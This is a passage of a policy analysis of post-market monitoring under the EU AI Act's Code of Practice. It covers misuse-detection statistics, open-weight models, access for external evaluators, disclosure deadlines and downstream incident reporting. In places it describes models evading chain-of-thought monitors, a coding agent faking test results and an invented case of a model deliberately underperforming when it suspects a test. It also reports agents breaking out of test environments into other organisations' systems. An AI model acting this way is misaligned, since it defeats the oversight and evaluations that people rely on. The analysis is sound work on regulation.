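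Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic's misuse reports of March and August 2025, which describe attempts to exploit its Claude models, how the company detected them and how it responded. Other providers can search their own logs for the same techniques. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, so readers cannot tell from the reports what share of misuse it detects. In late 2025, Anthropic's deployment standard for its more capable models also required monitoring, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the standard described its measures only as high-level outcomes.

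The last of the eleven methods concerns aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, chiefly hidden chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which some providers do not show users in full. Reading it can reveal, for example, that a coding agent has decided to fake a test result, even when its final message looks normal. Automated monitoring of this sort need not be expensive. In a 2025 assessment of sabotage by its own models, quoted by METR, Anthropic estimated that a simple monitor, even one built on a much weaker model, would probably catch most of the failures it considered. This estimate was a judgement about use inside the company, not a measured result.

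Monitoring chains of thought works only if the written reasoning is a reasonably accurate guide to what the model does. METR warns that models may learn to pursue side objectives without showing it in their chains of thought, and that some future models may not produce readable reasoning. In the middle tier of OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In the highest tier, chain-of-thought monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. A signatory that relies on this source therefore needs another one ready for its more capable models. Chains of thought also repeat what users have typed, so they need the same privacy protection as the logs.

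### A rare pattern in 50 million conversations

Misuse is hard to find in logs largely because it makes up such a small share of conversations. Suppose a provider handles 50 million conversations a week, and in 500 of them, or 1 in 100,000, users seek help with attacking the control systems of water plants. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic enough to show the problem.

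Reviewers will not find the pattern by reading a random sample. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 500, they would have to read about 300,000 conversations, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. They also could not tell from a single example that it was part of a pattern.

The provider therefore runs a classifier over every conversation. It catches 90 per cent of the misuse, or 450 of the 500 cases, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the almost 50 million harmless conversations, or about 50,000. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is therefore correct. Checking all the flags would take 72 people a 35-hour working week.

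Suppose the provider adds a slower, more careful model that rereads only the flagged conversations. It keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and discards 98 per cent of the false alarms.

| Per week | Classifier alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations for people to review | 50,450 | 1,405 |
| Real misuse among them | 450 | 405 |
| False alarms | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Misuse missed | 50 | 95 |
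| Review time at three minutes each | about 2,520 hours | about 70 hours |
| Staff cost at €40 an hour | about €100,900 | about €2,800 |

Two reviewers can now do the work, and strangers read 1,000 harmless conversations instead of 50,000, but another 45 cases a week are missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, since a provider might tolerate it for spam but not for attacks on drinking water. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same disguised wording gets past both, the table overstates how much the second check adds.

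False alarms also distort the trend. If misuse doubled to 1,000 conversations, the classifier alone would produce 450 more flags, a rise of less than 1 per cent and too small to notice. If harmless users began to write slightly differently and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent, it would produce 5,000 more, and the provider might report a sharp increase in misuse that had not happened. The same doubling of misuse would raise the number of flags left after the second check by 29 per cent, which is much easier to see. Raw flag counts alone therefore give the AI Office little information about whether the risk is changing.

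Grouping conversations by account helps further. For example, the 500 conversations might come from 20 accounts with 25 each, while other users hold about ten conversations a week. If false alarms were random, fewer than one harmless account in five million would collect three flags in a week, while practically all 20 attackers would. But false alarms cluster on people such as computer security lecturers, whose work involves asking alarming questions, so a person still has to review an account before the company closes it. Grouping also requires linking a user's conversations, which many privacy techniques aim to prevent, and an attacker can defeat it by opening a new account for each conversation.

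Privacy protection can hide the pattern. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 similar conversations, they will not see these 500. A lower minimum would reveal them but would also expose small groups of innocent people. The signatory could compromise by keeping a high minimum for general research on how people use the model and running separate, narrowly defined searches for the few dangers in its risk scenarios. Such searches find only what somebody has thought of in advance, so the general analysis and user reports are still necessary.

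An assessor should ask how the company knows that its classifier catches 90 per cent. Live traffic can hardly show this, because the 50 missed cases lie among almost 50 million unflagged conversations, and reviewers would have to read about three million to have a good chance of finding one. Companies can instead plant test conversations and count how many the system flags. If it flags 900 out of 1,000, the estimate is precise to within about two percentage points, but only for misuse that resembles what the company's staff have imagined.

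Even the cheaper arrangement needs classifiers, secure storage and trained reviewers for every risk the provider monitors this way. Small and medium-sized signatories may ask the AI Office for support with Measure 3.5.

### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish the parameters of their models, so anybody can download a copy and run it on their own computers. The provider sees none of the traffic from those copies, so it has no logs to search or accounts to close, and it learns of licence breaches only if somebody reports them. The Code reflects part of this difficulty, since it suggests monitoring hidden chains of thought only for models whose parameters cannot be downloaded.

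Most of the other methods still work, and public sources matter more. A provider can follow the sites where people share modified versions of its model and note which versions are advertised as no longer refusing dangerous requests. It can then download the most popular of these and evaluate them itself. The evaluations show what the modified versions can do but not how people use them. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a hosting company may serve a million people from one download, while a thousand other downloads may come from automated software and never be used.

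A provider that releases a model's weights and also offers the model through its own website or programming interface has to monitor it there. That traffic is not a representative sample of all use, because people who want to avoid filters and logs have an obvious reason to run a private copy. A rate of 1 in 100,000 on the provider's own service is therefore weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. Watermarks are also unreliable, because someone who controls the software can often switch them off or remove them by further training. Hosting companies and large customers may see use that the provider cannot, so agreements to share information with them are especially valuable for these models.

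How much monitoring the Code expects for a downloadable model is open to argument. Under the definition of "appropriate", monitoring has to be suitable for finding out whether the risk is still acceptable, and a missing source does not change that purpose. This suggests that a downloadable model does not call for less monitoring, even though METR's template promises methods that suit the company's release strategy. If the remaining sources are not enough to tell whether the risk is still acceptable, the provider should treat the gap as uncertainty and allow a wider safety margin before release.

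The decision before release also matters more because nobody can recall the copies. Measure 5.1 gives the example of withholding the parameters at first and widening access based on post-market monitoring. A company could offer the model only through its own service for six months, study the misuse it finds, and then decide whether to publish the parameters. Because that evidence would come from a model with its filters in place, the company would also have to test how the model behaves once someone has removed its safeguards by fine-tuning.

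Mistral AI, a signatory of the Code, publishes some of its models for download. According to ConductAtlas, a service independent of Mistral that tracks changes in companies' terms, these include Mistral Medium 3.5, released under a modified version of a common open-source licence. ConductAtlas also reports that Mistral's published description of the model leaves safety controls to the organisations that deploy it. It is unclear whether this model carries systemic risk in the legal sense. For a model that does carry such risk, a statement like this may determine how the companies divide responsibility among themselves, but it cannot transfer the provider's Article 55 duties to its customers.

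### When monitoring starts and ends

Post-market monitoring begins when the provider places the model on the market and ends with the model's "retirement" from the market, the term in the Code's glossary. Testing and internal use before release fall outside this period, but a signatory's continuous risk assessment and incident tracking still cover them, so a company cannot ignore an agent that breaks out of a test environment before release. OpenAI applies its own risk assessment to internal use in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight.

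Updates lengthen the monitoring period. In a passage that METR quotes, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider later develops from the same large initial training run as part of one model's life. So a new version with better coding skills is usually not a new model, and monitoring continues after the update. A provider that withdraws its spring version but sells an autumn version from the same training run has probably not retired the model either. The provider should record which version produced each result, or the figures from before and after an update will not be comparable.

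A model that runs only on the provider's computers leaves the EU market when the last customer in the Union loses access, so the date is easy to establish. A business customer with a long contract may keep an old model on the market for months after the provider removes it from its public website.

After a provider deletes a downloadable model from its own page, other companies may go on offering copies. Monitoring arguably continues for as long as anyone supplies the model commercially in the EU, which could be years. The glossary refers to the retirement of the model, not the end of the signatory's own offer, and the Code should be interpreted in a way that serves the assessment of systemic risk. The obligation could also be read as ending with the deletion, since the provider no longer supplies anything. A cautious signatory would keep at least the inexpensive sources going, such as the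 reporting form and searches of public forums, and would record its reasons before it stopped monitoring.

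## Giving outside evaluators access to the model

Measure 3.5 lets signatories choose among eleven monitoring methods, but it requires them to let independent external evaluators test a model free of charge while it is on the market. Signatories must not punish the evaluators for what they find. The evaluators design their own tests, so they may uncover dangers that the company's staff have overlooked.

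### From application to access

A signatory first publishes criteria for assessing applications from evaluators. The measure requires only that these be "suitable". Useful criteria would cover an applicant's experience with the risk in question, its computer security and its conflicts of interest. Signatories do not have to decide by a deadline, give reasons for a refusal or hear an appeal.

The signatory then gives an "adequate number" of evaluators "adequate free access" to:

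1. the most capable version on the market with regard to the systemic risk in question, which might be a programming model for cyber offence and a general chatbot for harmful manipulation;
2. that version's chains of thought, if available;
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with any available chains of thought. This is often a "helpful-only" model, which the company has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

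An invented example shows why evaluators need all three. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 hacking tasks. The released version refuses 180 and solves 8 of the other 20, a success rate of 4 per cent across all 200. The helpful-only version refuses none and solves 90, or 45 per cent, so an attacker who fully bypassed the safeguards could expect roughly that rate. The evaluator then reads the chains of thought for the 110 failures and finds that in 25 of them the model wrote that the task looked like a test and then deliberately gave a poor answer. If the model could have solved all 25, its true success rate would be 57.5 per cent.

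An evaluator with an ordinary customer account would see only the 4 per cent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the safeguards on commercial models can hide the models' capabilities. They add that limits on the number of requests may leave evaluators with too few results for reliable statistics.

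The signatory can provide access through an API (an interface through which the evaluator's software sends requests), on site, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. Free access matters because large tests are expensive. At €3 a run, running each of 200 tasks ten times on two versions of the model would cost €12,000. The signatory does not have to pay the evaluator's staff.

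A signatory does not have to give access if the model is a similarly safe or safer model, meaning one that carries no materially greater risk than a model the signatory can treat as a safe reference. This exemption applies separately to each risk, so a model could be exempt for chemical and biological threats while the signatory still had to give access to evaluators who test for cyber offence.

### Who counts as independent

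Under the Code's glossary, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

The definition excludes dependence, but not every payment. Free access cannot count as dependence, because then nobody could accept the offer in Measure 3.5. Fees are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models. Some decline, and no payment depends on the results. A large testing firm that earned 2 per cent of its income this way could risk displeasing OpenAI, but a small non-profit that earned 60 per cent could not, even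 if its contract guaranteed it complete freedom. The glossary does not set a percentage at which dependence begins.

Ownership can also be a problem. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Microsoft's AI Red Team among the testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so its testers would struggle to meet the Code's definition, however competent they were.

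The AI Office was still working on such questions eleven months after the Code appeared. Its *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. The workshop was to inform the requirements for the evaluators that providers engage under the Code.

### How this differs from evaluation before release

The Code also covers outside evaluators in Appendix 3.5, which applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory completes before releasing a model. It applies again when the signatory repeats that assessment later, for instance because the model's capabilities have changed materially. The two provisions are easy to confuse because both concern independent external evaluators and both exempt similarly safe or safer models.

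| | Access under Measure 3.5 | Evaluation under Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When | From release until retirement | Before release and at each later full assessment |
| How it starts | Evaluators apply | The signatory appoints evaluators |
| Qualifications | Criteria that the signatory publishes | Expertise in the risk and in testing, secure handling of information, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets the evaluator needs to see |
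| What evaluators get | Free access to the released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Adequate access, information, time and other resources, including a view of the model's internal workings where appropriate |
| The evaluator's test data | The signatory may store and analyse results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk | The signatory needs express permission to store or analyse inputs and outputs |
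| If no suitable evaluator is available | No exception | The signatory may proceed after an early search, but must allow for the extra uncertainty |

Appendix 3.5 is meant to produce an evaluation, but Measure 3.5 only creates an opportunity for one. A signatory could publish fair criteria and still receive no applications for one of its risks. If that happens, an assessor should ask where the signatory advertised the criteria and whether they were so strict that hardly anyone could meet them.

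A signatory cannot normally use one provision to satisfy the other. If an institute tests a model for four weeks before release and loses access on release day, that testing does not count towards post-market monitoring. The institute could apply again under the published criteria and, if accepted, study the model with the tools and software that customers use, which may not have existed during the earlier test.

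Access for regulators is separate, so a signatory that gives the Commission everything it asks for must still give independent evaluators access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May 2026 the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What evaluators can rely on

Test questions lose their value once a company has trained a model on them, because the model may learn the expected answers without becoming safer. Signatories therefore do not train their models on evaluators' inputs or outputs without express permission. They may look at the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but not to collect ideas for new products.

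If an evaluator finds a jailbreak, the training rule requires the company to get the evaluator's permission before making the obvious repair, which is to train the model to refuse the prompts that worked. Without permission, the company can write its own examples of the same trick to train on. It can probably also use the evaluator's prompts to build a separate filter, since the filter would serve to reduce systemic risk and would not count as a "model", a word the glossary reserves for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

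Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. Suing an evaluator for breaking the terms of use would be legal retaliation, and closing its account would be technical. According to Samwald and colleagues, the promise holds as long as evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly permitted it;
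2. do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows;
3. do not intentionally put the public's safety or security at significant risk through the way they use their access;
4. do not threaten the signatory, its users or others in the value chain with what they have found. Disclosure under policies and deadlines agreed in advance does not count as a threat;
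5. follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly.

The word "intentionally" protects evaluators who make honest mistakes. If a test agent escapes because somebody misconfigured a network, the evaluator does not necessarily lose its protection. But that protection binds only the signatory, so a company whose systems the agent entered could still sue the evaluator, and a prosecutor could still investigate.

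The promise also does not mention commercial pressure, such as cancelling a research grant, and it is unclear whether rejecting a critic's next application would count as technical retaliation. Evaluators are not parties to the Code, so they may be unable to enforce the promise in court. A careful evaluator would therefore ask the signatory to write the promise and its conditions into their access agreement.

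### One finding, from discovery to publication

The disclosure procedure in the fifth condition must limit how long a signatory can delay or block publication. The limit can be at most 30 business days from the date the signatory learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary. In ordinary software security, researchers often give companies 90 calendar days, about twice as long.

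Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain wording makes a released model write software for attacking the controls of water plants. The calendar for 2027 could look like this:

| Date | Business day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 23 February | | The evaluator discovers the wording and begins repeating the test to rule out chance. |
| Monday 1 March | 0 | The evaluator sends its findings through the published procedure, and the signatory learns of them. |
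| Wednesday 3 March | 2 | The signatory reproduces the fault, searches its logs for earlier uses and considers whether to update the Model Report. |
| Monday 22 March | 15 | The signatory installs a filter. The evaluator tests it and finds that it stops most variants. |
| Wednesday 14 April | 30 | The last day on which the signatory can ordinarily hold back publication. |
| Thursday 15 April | | The evaluator publishes, whether or not the repair is complete. |

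The count leaves out Good Friday and Easter Monday. If both were business days, the limit would fall on Monday 12 April. The Code does not define a business day, so the procedure should name the country whose public holidays apply. The evaluator should also keep proof of when it sent the findings, because a dispute may depend on when the signatory learned of them.

If the log search on 3 March shows that somebody has already used the wording in a real attack, the signatory may also have to report a serious incident. Incident reports have their own deadlines, and the signatory cannot wait for the evaluator to publish before reporting. The 30-day rule covers only publication, so it does not give the signatory a right to stop the evaluator from informing the AI Office earlier, although a confidentiality agreement might.

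The exception could matter if no filter worked. The measure gives the example of a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk, and detailed instructions for attacking water plants might well do so. But nobody is responsible for settling a disagreement over the exception in advance, and the exception has no time limit of its own. An evaluator might lose its protection if it publishes against the signatory's wishes, but waiting for agreement could take months. They could compromise by announcing the fault and its severity on 15 April and holding back the exact wording. The signatory would then have to justify delaying only the dangerous part.

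### What providers offered in 2025 and 2026

Most outside testing that companies described in these years took place before release. Future of Life Institute reports that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. At least one evaluator could use a version without filters and a helpful-only or base model (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests). OpenAI could therefore already provide the third item on the Measure 3.5 list.

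In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported giving an evaluator more than three weeks before release, and another company reported giving more than two. Neither reported letting evaluators fine-tune a model without safety checks or work directly on its internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Appendix 3.4 of the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations in a full risk assessment.

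Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and METR as outside testers of its models. Such partnerships bring in skilled evaluators, some with knowledge of classified threats, but they are not an open application process. A university group with a new way of testing for manipulation could not learn from a list of partners how to become a partner itself.

OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models before release. OpenAI's public summary of its Framework contains no criteria for selecting evaluators after release, and says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". A signatory can publish its criteria elsewhere, so their absence from the summary does not prove a breach. An assessor should ask OpenAI where and when it published the criteria.

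In excerpts from its contracts for testing before release, which OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators must get the company's written approval before they publish their work, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports that METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published after such a review. The excerpts do not breach the 30-day rule, because they concern work before release, but a signatory that reused them for evaluators under Measure 3.5 would have to add the limit.

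It would also have to change the definition of confidential information, which in the OpenAI excerpts includes the outputs of any model version the company has not publicly released. Helpful-only versions normally stay private even after the main model is released, so evaluators would still need approval to publish their most important results.

### Researchers whom no company has selected

Researchers asked AI companies for this kind of protection before the Code existed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains why many of them hesitated to test commercial models. They feared losing accounts they needed for other work, and usage policies did not make clear which tests a company would tolerate. Some preferred Meta's Llama models because they could download and test them locally without risking an account ban for breaking a usage policy.

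The paper proposed that companies commit to a "safe harbour" that would protect public interest research from both legal action and account suspension. Measure 3.5 covers the same two threats and differs mainly in who benefits. The 2024 proposal was for anyone who did such research in good faith and followed the rules, while the Code's promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom the signatory has admitted.

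The narrower reading of the promise is more natural because one of the five conditions concerns how evaluators use "their access", so a researcher with an ordinary account should not rely on Measure 3.5 for protection. A broader reading is possible because the glossary defines independence without requiring that a company has selected the evaluator, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

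This leaves out people who may find important faults. The 2024 paper mentions an artist whose independent tests showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". An artist would probably not meet a company's criteria for evaluators of systemic risk, and might not think of applying. Signatories could, in their terms of use, extend the same promise to all good-faith researchers, but the Code does not require this.

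### What counts as adequate

The word "adequate" describes both the number of evaluators and their access, and the glossary does not define it. A signatory might admit two evaluators for a week and claim to have met its commitment. Charnock and colleagues criticise similar vagueness in the Code's rules on evaluation before release, and propose three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators can send requests and read the answers ("black-box" access), and receive little other information.
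- At the second, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words, and receive substantial information about it.
- At the third, they have full access to the model's workings, can fine-tune it, and receive comprehensive information.

All three items in Measure 3.5 count as black-box access under the paper's definition, since an evaluator can question a helpful-only model and read its chains of thought without seeing inside it. Under the paper's proposal, the first level of access is suitable for minor updates and for models with low systemic risk. Many minor updates will be exempt from Measure 3.5 as similarly safe or safer models. For models that are not exempt, a signatory that provides only the listed items may be giving evaluators less than they need, although the proposed levels have no legal force.

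An open standard has an advantage over a fixed number of evaluators or hours, which would soon be out of date and would suit neither a small company with one model nor a large one with ten. The access must still "facilitate post-market monitoring", which sets a minimum. A signatory would find it hard to defend having no evaluator for a risk that is not exempt, or request limits so low that evaluators could not repeat their tests. An assessor can ask for the number of applications and refusals for each risk, the time between application and access, and the limits on use.

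The provider's power to choose its own evaluators is harder to defend. A company can prefer applicants who were lenient in the past, and evaluators who hope for renewed access have a reason to be tactful. Published criteria help only if somebody compares them with the decisions, which outsiders cannot do without knowing who applied. The AI Office can request records of who applied, and has already asked providers about evaluators' access. An independent body that vetted applicants for all signatories would be a better safeguard. It would also spare small evaluators from applying to each company separately.

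Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies also criticised the external risk assessments in the March 2025 draft as "burdensome". Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that external evaluation brings in a wider range of expertise and builds trust that the results are objective. Charnock and colleagues accept that external evaluation takes up staff time, and suggest common standards and a single contact person at each company.

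### Versions with few safeguards

A helpful-only model is dangerous because it does what the user asks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use one to prepare a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry trade secrets from one to another. Thieves might also find it easier to break into a small research group than into the provider.

Tests can go wrong without any bad intent. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, and that the company imposed security requirements on outside evaluators when it resumed external cyber testing. The article describes independent testing as an additional security boundary. The provider controls the model, but others may run the network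 and the isolated environment around it.

These dangers are a reason for strict conditions, which Measure 3.5 allows. A signatory may set different numbers of evaluators, selection criteria and security measures for the released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It could admit 50 groups to the released version and only four to the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and interfaces that let evaluators test the model without receiving its parameters. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could come to the company's premises.

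The measure contains no general exemption for security. A signatory that gave no outside evaluators access to the helpful-only version of its model would have to explain why even supervised access on its own premises was too dangerous.

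## Learning about incidents in products built on the model

Outside evaluators find faults under test conditions, but real harm often occurs in a product that another company built and affects people who have never dealt with the model's provider. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists recent cases, including a $25.6 million financial scam, help with planning explosives attacks and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. The provider must report serious incidents under Article 55, but the people who notice the harm often have no duty to tell the provider.

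### Who sees what

A provider can learn the most about incidents in products it runs itself, such as a chatbot or coding agent. It can store the conversations, knows which version of the model answered, manages the accounts and receives most of the complaints. Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to monitor the model in its own systems, including both products for sale and systems that it only "deploys", such as its own help desk if that runs on the model. The provider can still miss some harm. If a bank buys the chatbot for its staff, they may complain to the bank's IT department, and the provider cannot see what an employee did with a wrong answer.

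When another company's product uses the model through the provider's API, the provider can record each request and answer unless it has promised not to. In a medical app, for example, it usually cannot see the database that supplied text for the request, the software that edits the answer or the screen on which a doctor reads it. A thousand doctors may also look like one customer, because all their requests arrive through the app maker's account.

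A product's developer may get the model through a cloud host instead of directly from the model's provider. If the host runs the model on its own servers and sells access to customers, the provider may receive only usage totals, depending on its contract with the host. The provider has no logs from downloaded copies. If someone has trained a downloaded copy further and renamed it, the people who use the product may not know whose model it came from.

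| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who hears the complaint | Who has a duty to tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own product | The provider | The provider, or an employer that bought the product | The provider tells the AI Office |
| Another company's product, through the provider's API | The provider has requests and answers, unless it keeps none; the app maker has the rest | The deployer or the app maker | The provider tells the AI Office; the app maker need not tell the provider |
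| Another company's product, through a cloud host | The host and the app maker | The deployer, the app maker or the host | As above; the host need not tell the provider either |
| A downloaded and modified model | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | The original provider tells the AI Office, or the modifier does if it has become a provider |

The last column covers only the duties for models. If the product is a high-risk AI system, deployers will also have to tell the system's provider about incidents, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, and that provider will have to tell a national authority. The model's provider may not hear about the incident this way either. According to the European Commission, the Act requires model providers to give app makers documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations. Articles 53 to 55 don't require app makers to send information back, because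 they bind only model providers.

A developer may not know that its model is in use in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reproduced by the marketing news site PPC Land (2025), a model counts as being on the EU market if its developer supplies it to an app maker outside the EU and the app maker then sells its product in the EU. The developer is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the app maker becomes the provider and could owe incident reports for a model whose training it knows little about.

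### A complaint that arrives too late

Suppose the hospital app from the earlier example runs through the model provider's API. On 1 March the app leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, and the patient has a severe reaction that night. The hospital reviews the case and complains to the app maker on 15 March. The app maker's engineers spend three weeks checking their own software, then contact the model provider on 5 April.

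The provider in this example deletes requests and answers after 30 days, so it deleted this request and its answer on 31 March. Everybody has behaved reasonably, but the provider can no longer tell whether the fault was in the app, which may not have sent the line about the allergy, or in the model, which may have left it out of the summary.

In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that information about an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of the incident. They therefore accept that they need to have tracking processes in place before an incident occurs.

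### What Measure 9.1 adds

Measure 9.1 sets out how signatories look for serious incidents. Besides considering the eleven monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, they commit to two further steps, which Samwald and colleagues word more firmly:

1. They review other sources of information, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.
2. They make it easier for downstream modifiers, downstream providers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available".

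The first step has to include some outside sources, but a signatory can choose which ones and how often to check them. A news report will often name the hospital and perhaps the app, but not the model. The signatory therefore needs a list of the products that use its model, or its staff could read the report and assume it concerns only another company.

Under the second step, signatories need only inform people of reporting channels that exist, which is weaker than the Future of Life Institute's summary of it as "enabling" others to report through clear channels. The channel can lead to the signatory or to the authorities, so on a literal reading a signatory could open none of its own and refer everybody to the AI Office. That would be hard to reconcile with the measure's purpose, which is to keep track of incidents, and the signatory might not learn of them because the AI Office need not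 pass on the reports it receives.

Existing reporting channels do not always suit the people who see the harm. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* provides a form for requesting model documentation and making copyright complaints. It directs anyone with a security issue or incident to the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which calls for an encrypted report. A ward nurse would probably give up at that step, though a security researcher would find it normal. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* invites downstream providers to ask about the documentation form required by the Code's transparency chapter, which is separate from reporting harm. Both companies may also let business customers report incidents through support staff or account managers.

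A signatory also has no direct contact with most users of other companies' products. It can publish an address for incident reports on its website, but a nurse who does not know which model an app uses will not look there. It would do better to ask app makers to show the address in their products, beside the button for reporting a wrong answer.

Measure 9.1 binds only signatories, and other providers can choose their own sources. App makers, cloud hosts and hospitals have made no commitments under the Code, so Measure 9.1 gives a signatory no right to an app maker's logs. The app maker can refuse a request for them, or reply only that it is looking into the matter.

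### What a signatory must know about integration

Under Measure 10.1, signatories commit to keeping a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, and to giving it to the AI Office on request. The description must explain how the software components build on or feed into each other, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A signatory that knows nothing about a hospital app built on its model therefore need not describe it, and the measure does not require it to ask. Signatories keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

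Signatories explain in the Model Report their uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems. A material change in those integrations is one example of a reason to update the report. If a signatory assumed that customers would use its model for office work, and hundreds of them then connected it to industrial machinery, it could not easily justify its risk assessment by saying that nobody had told it about the change. An assessor could compare the assumptions in the Model Report with the signatory's customer list, its sales material and the integrations it advertises.

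The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, which gives signatories an incentive to know less. A signatory with good contacts among its customers will learn of more incidents and have more deadlines to meet. One that learned of an incident from a newspaper months later could still report it on time. The AI Office should therefore not treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety. It should also ask how the signatory learned of each incident and how long after the harm.

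### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For example, if the original model took 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. A company that trained it further on medical texts with 6 × 10^21 operations would have used one ten-thousandth of the original compute, far too little to become a provider. A company that passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, and must notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties, including incident reporting.

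Developers often keep secret how much compute they used in training. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example above, a modification that used 5 × 10^24 operations would, oddly, make the company a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

The guidelines justify the one-third test on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But computation is a poor measure of danger here, because a small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that such a change makes a significant difference to systemic risk even below the threshold. However, its FAQ ties provider status specifically to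 the one-third figure. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold. The law firm infers from this that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Code's incident-reporting deadlines support that reading because they apply where a signatory's model contributed "directly or indirectly" to an incident. The original provider may then have to report an incident in a version it has never seen, while the modifier, which has the logs, need not report it as a model provider.

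When a customer instead fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the customer uploads examples, but the provider does the training and often keeps the resulting parameters. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the provider counts as the modifier, the new version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the provider will have more evidence after an incident. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, in a later list of questions and answers, links responsibility to the degree of modification and to operational control over the resulting system.

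### Going directly to the AI Office

An app maker that believes its model's provider has infringed the AI Act can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, explains the procedure. The app maker fills in and signs a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, and emails the form with any evidence. According to ai-act-law.eu, the complaint must name a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the app maker alleges an infringement.

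The channel is therefore for allegations of lawbreaking, not reports of harm. In the allergy case, the app maker could not complain just because the model made a serious mistake. It would have grounds if it had told the provider about a series of such cases and had reason to believe that the provider never reported them. The hospital and the patient cannot use the channel at all. A modifier that only republishes a changed model seems to be excluded too, because the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, requires a downstream provider to supply an AI system.

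Complaints are confidential but not anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused company can access the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case. A small app maker that depends on one supplier may decide complaining is too risky. Many app makers will probably use the channel only after switching to another model.

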